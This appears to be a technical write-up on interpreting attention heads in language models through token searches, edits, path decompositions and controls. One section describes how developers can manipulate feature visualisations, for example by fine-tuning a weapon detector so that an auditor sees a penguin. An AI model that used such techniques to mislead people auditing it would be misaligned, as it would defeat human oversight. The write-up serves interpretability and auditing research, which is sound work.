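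The output can also be long while the margin is low at every position outside the sink. Several positions are then supplying the output together, either because the head averages over many tokens or because the text repeats one of them.

A text that does well on every target still needs the other checks, because one unusual vector at the key position can raise the score, the margin and the output together.

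### Ranking the value among ordinary texts

Cardoso and colleagues use two measures for latents, the activation rank and the activation ratio. Attention scores can be negative, which makes the ratio misleading, so only the rank suits them.

Suppose a head never gives a token outside the sink more than 20% of its attention in ordinary text, and a search finds a text in which one token receives 40%. The margins are −1.39 and −0.41. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.29, which makes the search look like a failure even though the attention has doubled. With raw scores, the ratio also depends on constants that don't affect attention. For example, adding 10 to scores of 8 and 4 changes their ratio from 2 to 1.29.

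The rank avoids both problems because it depends only on the order of the values. The ordinary texts need to have the same length and query position as the text found. For a score or margin, they also need the same distance between query and key.

The comparison also needs enough ordinary texts. A run of EPO tests 76,800 variants, and the best of 76,800 random ordinary texts would beat the best of another 1,000 about 99% of the time. Beating 1,000 texts therefore doesn't show that a search does better than random sampling. Thompson and colleagues compared their results for the "example" neuron with the best excerpts from 500 million tokens. At a fairly normal level of fluency, the search still reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher.

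If a text scores higher than every ordinary text, its rank doesn't show by how much. For random directions, Thompson and colleagues measured how many standard deviations a value lay above the average of 1,024 random texts. This measure also works when values are negative, because shifting or stretching the scale doesn't change it. For a head, ordinary text is probably a better baseline than random tokens, which may put the earlier layers in an unusual state.

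If some ordinary texts score higher than the text found, the search has failed, and those texts are the better guide to the head.

### Repeating the search and grouping the results

The line-width head that Luger and colleagues studied with HeadVis responds to years, long words and line breaks, so a search that ended at "1776" would make it look as if the head responds only to years. The three behaviours accounted for most of the ordinary examples the researchers inspected, so a single maximum would miss much of what the head does.

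Other studies disagree about how common heads with several roles are. Kissane and colleagues estimated about 90% for GPT-2 small. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) tested heads for 20 relations in four categories, such as translation and factual knowledge. Among heads with at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 xl, 20% in Pythia 12B and 11% in Llama 3.1 70B had relations from several categories. These lower figures don't count any role outside the 20 relations. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a clear example, a head that mostly continues sequences, as from "First" to "Second", but also completes acronyms.

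Finding all of a head's behaviours takes many runs. If one run in 20 leads to a particular behaviour, 60 independent runs still have about a 5% chance of missing it. The share of runs that lead to a behaviour also may not match how often that behaviour occurs in ordinary text.

One can group the results as Luger and colleagues did. They took the token pairs with the largest outputs and collected the query, the key and the weighted source vector for each pair. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For the line-width head, each of the three sets of vectors separated into the same three behaviours. They treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation may have no effect on the attention score. They have not run a stricter test, which would be to split the head into three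 heads with one behaviour each and check that the three together reproduce the original.

Distances between queries or between keys also depend on the head's arbitrary coordinates. The weighted source vectors lie in the residual stream and don't have this problem, so they are the safest basis for grouping.

Grouping can also split one behaviour into several. The answer-selection head copies content that the model has marked as relevant. Different features were active when it handled multiple-choice questions, sentiment labels and dialogue, which would suggest three behaviours. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has only one, though they looked at only a handful of examples. When they passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights, it came out close to other features that mark relevant content, even though these were nearly perpendicular to it in the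 residual stream.

The weaker results are worth keeping too. In the 60 runs on the "example" neuron, nearly every text with an activation above 5 contained a phrase related to examples, but many other kinds of text reached activations of up to 5. Keeping only the best runs would have missed those other kinds.

### Editing one token at a time

The next step is to find out which tokens the activation depends on. Thompson and colleagues used gradients to pick 32 replacements for each token of a text and recorded the largest and smallest drops in activation. If even the smallest drop is large, the exact token matters, but if only the largest drop is large, some replacements work as well as the original. At 32 replacements per token, a 12-token text needs 384 runs. Replacing one token at a time can miss tokens that duplicate each other, as in "i.e. for example", so it helps to replace some pairs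 as well.

Each edit to the text should be judged by its effect on the head's raw attention score, margin and output, because a new token may lower the attention weight merely by taking a share of the attention.

Edits can also reveal the limits of a behaviour. The line-width head's attention patterns and the features behind its scores both suggested that it handled all years from 1000 to 1999 alike. When Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in the same sentence, they found strong attention only from 1000 to 1986. A search for the highest value returns one year from this range and doesn't show where the range ends.

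#### Choosing edits that separate two explanations

An edit is most useful when two explanations predict different results. Kissane and colleagues studied a latent that seemed to respond when the model could predict "board" from an earlier occurrence in the text. The latent might instead have responded to any confident prediction of "board". They wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails "on a chalk", where the model predicts "board", and the latent stayed inactive. When they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence, the latent became active.

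Replacing a word in the text can also expose a shortcut. In one *ContextBench* task, the search had to change a sentence so that the model would call a healthcare plan "rash" instead of "sound". The search produced near-gibberish containing "shingles", "fever" and "headache", which exploits the medical meaning of "rash". *ContextBench* relies on manual inspection to separate informative shortcuts from meaningless artefacts. Replacing "shingles" with another illness, and then with an unrelated word, would be a more systematic check.

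#### A head that avoids a match

Luger and colleagues used edits most extensively on a head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose attention patterns were hard to read. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08, and replacing it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, cut it to 0.10.

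The drop from 0.87 exaggerates the effect, because most replacements lowered the attention considerably. The median weight with the other 51 African countries was 0.27. It is fairer to compare the 0.08 for Zambia with this median, and the difference still supports the idea that the head avoids matching a country with itself. An edit that removes a token should always have a control that puts another token of the same kind in its place.

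They also tested the idea on 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The vectors explain this result. With the average over countries or cities subtracted, a country's query had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities was 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign of the similarity.

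This rule is hard to find with activation maximisation because it describes what the head gives low scores to. With "France" as the query, a search for the highest score might return almost any place outside France. A search for the lowest raw score with the same query should return French cities, which would make the rule much easier to see. Running both searches is sensible whenever the maxima seem to have nothing in common.

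### When the attended token is only a carrier

The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so the attention from "Ivory" to "a" still needs an explanation. When Luger and colleagues split the attention score into pairs of features, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key, so the model had placed a Zambian feature at "a".

The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues ranked all the model's heads by how strongly each attended from "a" to "chikumbuso". A head in an earlier layer attended strongly between these words, and its OV matrix writes the same Zambian features that the later head reads in its keys. They established this link from attention and weights. Replacing "chikumbuso" while leaving "a" in place would test it directly.

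A search could easily produce a text like this one and report "Ivory" and "a" as the highest-scoring pair. Someone reading only those tokens might conclude that the head attends to articles. The edits therefore have to cover every token up to the query, not just the two in the pair. If replacing a third token removes the match, the next step is to look for an earlier head that attends from the key position to that token.

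### Freezing the attention pattern or the values

Editing shows which tokens matter but not whether they raise the target through the attention weights or through the source vectors. To separate these, a researcher can combine the weights from one text with the source vectors from another. Write a_j and u_j for the weights and source vectors in the text at the start of the search, and a′_j and u′_j for those in the text found, which must have the same length. The change in the output is exactly

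o′ − o = Σ_j (a′_j − a_j) u_j + Σ_j a_j (u′_j − u_j) + Σ_j (a′_j − a_j)(u′_j − u_j)

The first two sums are the attention path and the value path, and the third appears only when both the pattern and the values change. For example, suppose the query at first gives the key 10% of its attention and the key's source vector extends 1 along d. In the text found, these figures are 90% and 6. If the other positions contribute nothing, the four combinations are:

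| Attention weights from | Source vectors from | Output along d |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | Starting text | 0.1 |
| Text found | Starting text | 0.9 |
| Starting text | Text found | 0.6 |
| Text found | Text found | 5.4 |

The gain is 5.3, of which 0.8 comes from the pattern alone, 0.5 from the values alone and 4.0 from the two together. Freezing the pattern removes 91% of the gain, while freezing the values removes 85%, so either test alone would seem to identify the main cause. Reporting all four combinations avoids this mistake.

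A text is evidence about the OV matrix if its gain comes almost entirely from the values, and about the match between query and key if its gain comes from the attention pattern.

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, separates the attention weights from the values in a similar way. Its value patch changes the values and keeps the attention weights. Its key patch recomputes one head's scores using the query from one input and the image keys from another, and keeps the values fixed. The key patch is also useful when the search maximises the attention score, where freezing the values would make no difference. Scoring the old query against the new key, and the new query against the old key, shows whether the query or the key produced the gain.

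The balance between the attention pattern and the OV part varies in published results. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) changed each separately in single heads, using four arrangements of the evidence in a prompt. In one arrangement, changing only the pattern of one head scored 0.35 on the paper's measure of recovery, and changing only the OV part scored 0.88. These scores add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. The OV part also mattered more in two other arrangements, and both had substantial effects in the fourth.

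Optimised changes to a model's internal state may act through attention weights more than ordinary changes do. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared replacing the whole internal state at one point with replacing only a part of it that an optimiser had selected. Freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of the whole replacement. With the optimised replacement, the part of the effect that bypassed the intended route ran largely through attention weights. The paper's explanation is that an attention weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001, and an optimiser can find a direction that raises the score that much. A token search is also an optimiser, so it may raise attention weights that stay near zero on ordinary text. But the experiment changed internal vectors directly, and real tokens may not be able to change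 the scores as much.

### Comparing with other heads in the layer

All the heads in a layer read the same vectors, which a few very large components can dominate. If a text causes the earlier layers to produce such vectors, many heads may reach extreme values at once, and a high value for the head under study is then weak evidence of what that head does.

To detect this, one can run the text once and rank every head's largest margin and output size among that head's own values on ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer, the text is specific to the target head if that head exceeds all of its ordinary values while the other 11 in its layer stay near the middle of theirs. If most of the others also exceed their ordinary values, the cause probably lies in earlier layers.

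Running the same search for several heads in the layer makes the comparison stronger. Each text should score highest on the head it was found for. If the same text gets the top score on many heads, it probably activates them through something they share.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) used two related controls when copying head outputs from one prompt into another. The effect had to be larger than that of copying outputs from the same number of random heads outside the circuit, and larger than that of copying from a prompt that followed the same rule with different tokens. In a text search, the equivalent of the second control is a text with the same structure as the one found but different words.

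Two heads may respond to the same text because their functions are related, so a shared response is not always an artefact. In Llama 3.1 models, groups of heads share the same keys and values, and *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* found that heads in the same group often implement the same relation, or one promotes what another suppresses. It is therefore better to compare a head with heads outside its group.

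### Visualisations that someone has manipulated

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a developer can make activation maximisation produce almost any picture. They added a small circuit to an image network. The circuit recognised synthetic images and switched a unit to a different response for them. The visualisations changed completely, while accuracy on natural images fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. However, anyone inspecting the network's architecture could find the extra units.

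Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar result without adding any units. They fine-tuned a network so that its activations on natural images stayed nearly the same, but changed its response to the unnatural images that a search passes through on the way from its starting noise. In that region, the activation f for an image q approximates

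f(q) = C − (γ/2) ‖q_t − q‖²

where q_t is an image that the attacker has chosen and C and γ are constants. The gradient is γ(q_t − q), which points straight at the chosen image.

In one test, they used a weapon detector that classified assault rifles as harmless. An auditor could have discovered the fault by visualising the feature for assault rifles. After the fine-tuning, the visualisation showed a penguin, although the feature still separated rifles from other images perfectly. An auditor could still have detected the manipulation from the natural images with the highest activations. The top 100 before and after the attack had an overlap of 0.84 (images in both lists as a share of those in either), and neither list contained penguins.

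The attack applies only partly to a token search. It relies on a continuous path from a known starting region, whereas a token search jumps between real tokens and runs the model on each candidate. A misleading gradient can therefore make the search miss good swaps, but it can't make a low-value text score highly. An attacker could still train a head to respond to some meaningless text and to partial matches of it, which would lead the search to that text. No one appears to have demonstrated this on a language model. Starting from ordinary texts that the developer could not predict, or choosing candidates without gradients, would make it harder.

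The simplest defence is still to compare the text found with the highest-scoring ordinary texts, though Geirhos and colleagues point out that people can manipulate those examples too. For a model that nobody has tampered with, the experiments mainly show that a unit's behaviour at its maximum can differ from its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

### Does extreme text describe ordinary behaviour?

Geirhos and colleagues found signs of such a gap in an unmodified image network, Inception-V1. They compared the activations that synthetic and natural images of the same class produced in each layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two natural images of the same class and 0 is the similarity between images of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. They activated the right class at the end, but the network seemed to process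 them differently from natural images before that.

They also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing a function's highest and lowest values and the inputs that produce them does not guarantee better predictions on other inputs than guessing the midpoint. This is a worst-case result, so maxima may still be informative about networks trained on real data, but a researcher has to show that in each case.

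The best reply is that a search can find activating text that a corpus rarely contains, such as the misspelling "exmaple" for the "example" neuron, and users do make such mistakes. People looking for hidden triggers search because the text they want is rare.

Both positions can be correct for different texts. To find out which applies, one can state the result as a rule and test it on new ordinary texts, chosen without looking at the head's activity. Half should satisfy the rule, and half should be similar but not satisfy it. If the head's margin or output is clearly higher in the first half, the rule describes how the head behaves on ordinary text.

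Luger and colleagues' work on countries and cities shows why constructed sentences aren't enough to check what a head does. Their rule succeeded in 98% of the sentences they wrote, but many of the head's strongest examples from ordinary text did not clearly fit it, and some were not about places. They concluded that they had isolated only part of what the head does.

If ordinary texts that satisfy the rule are too rare to test, the researcher can write new ones. The researcher can also adapt the comparison from Inception-V1 by recording what the earlier heads write at the query and key positions, both in the text found and in ordinary texts where the head is active. If these outputs are about as similar as those from two ordinary texts with the same behaviour, the search has probably found a rare input to a familiar mechanism, as with "exmaple". If they are no more similar than those from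 unrelated texts, but the head still responds to the newly written examples, the head has a separate response that ordinary text seldom triggers. If the head responds only to the exact text that the search returned, that text does little to explain the head.
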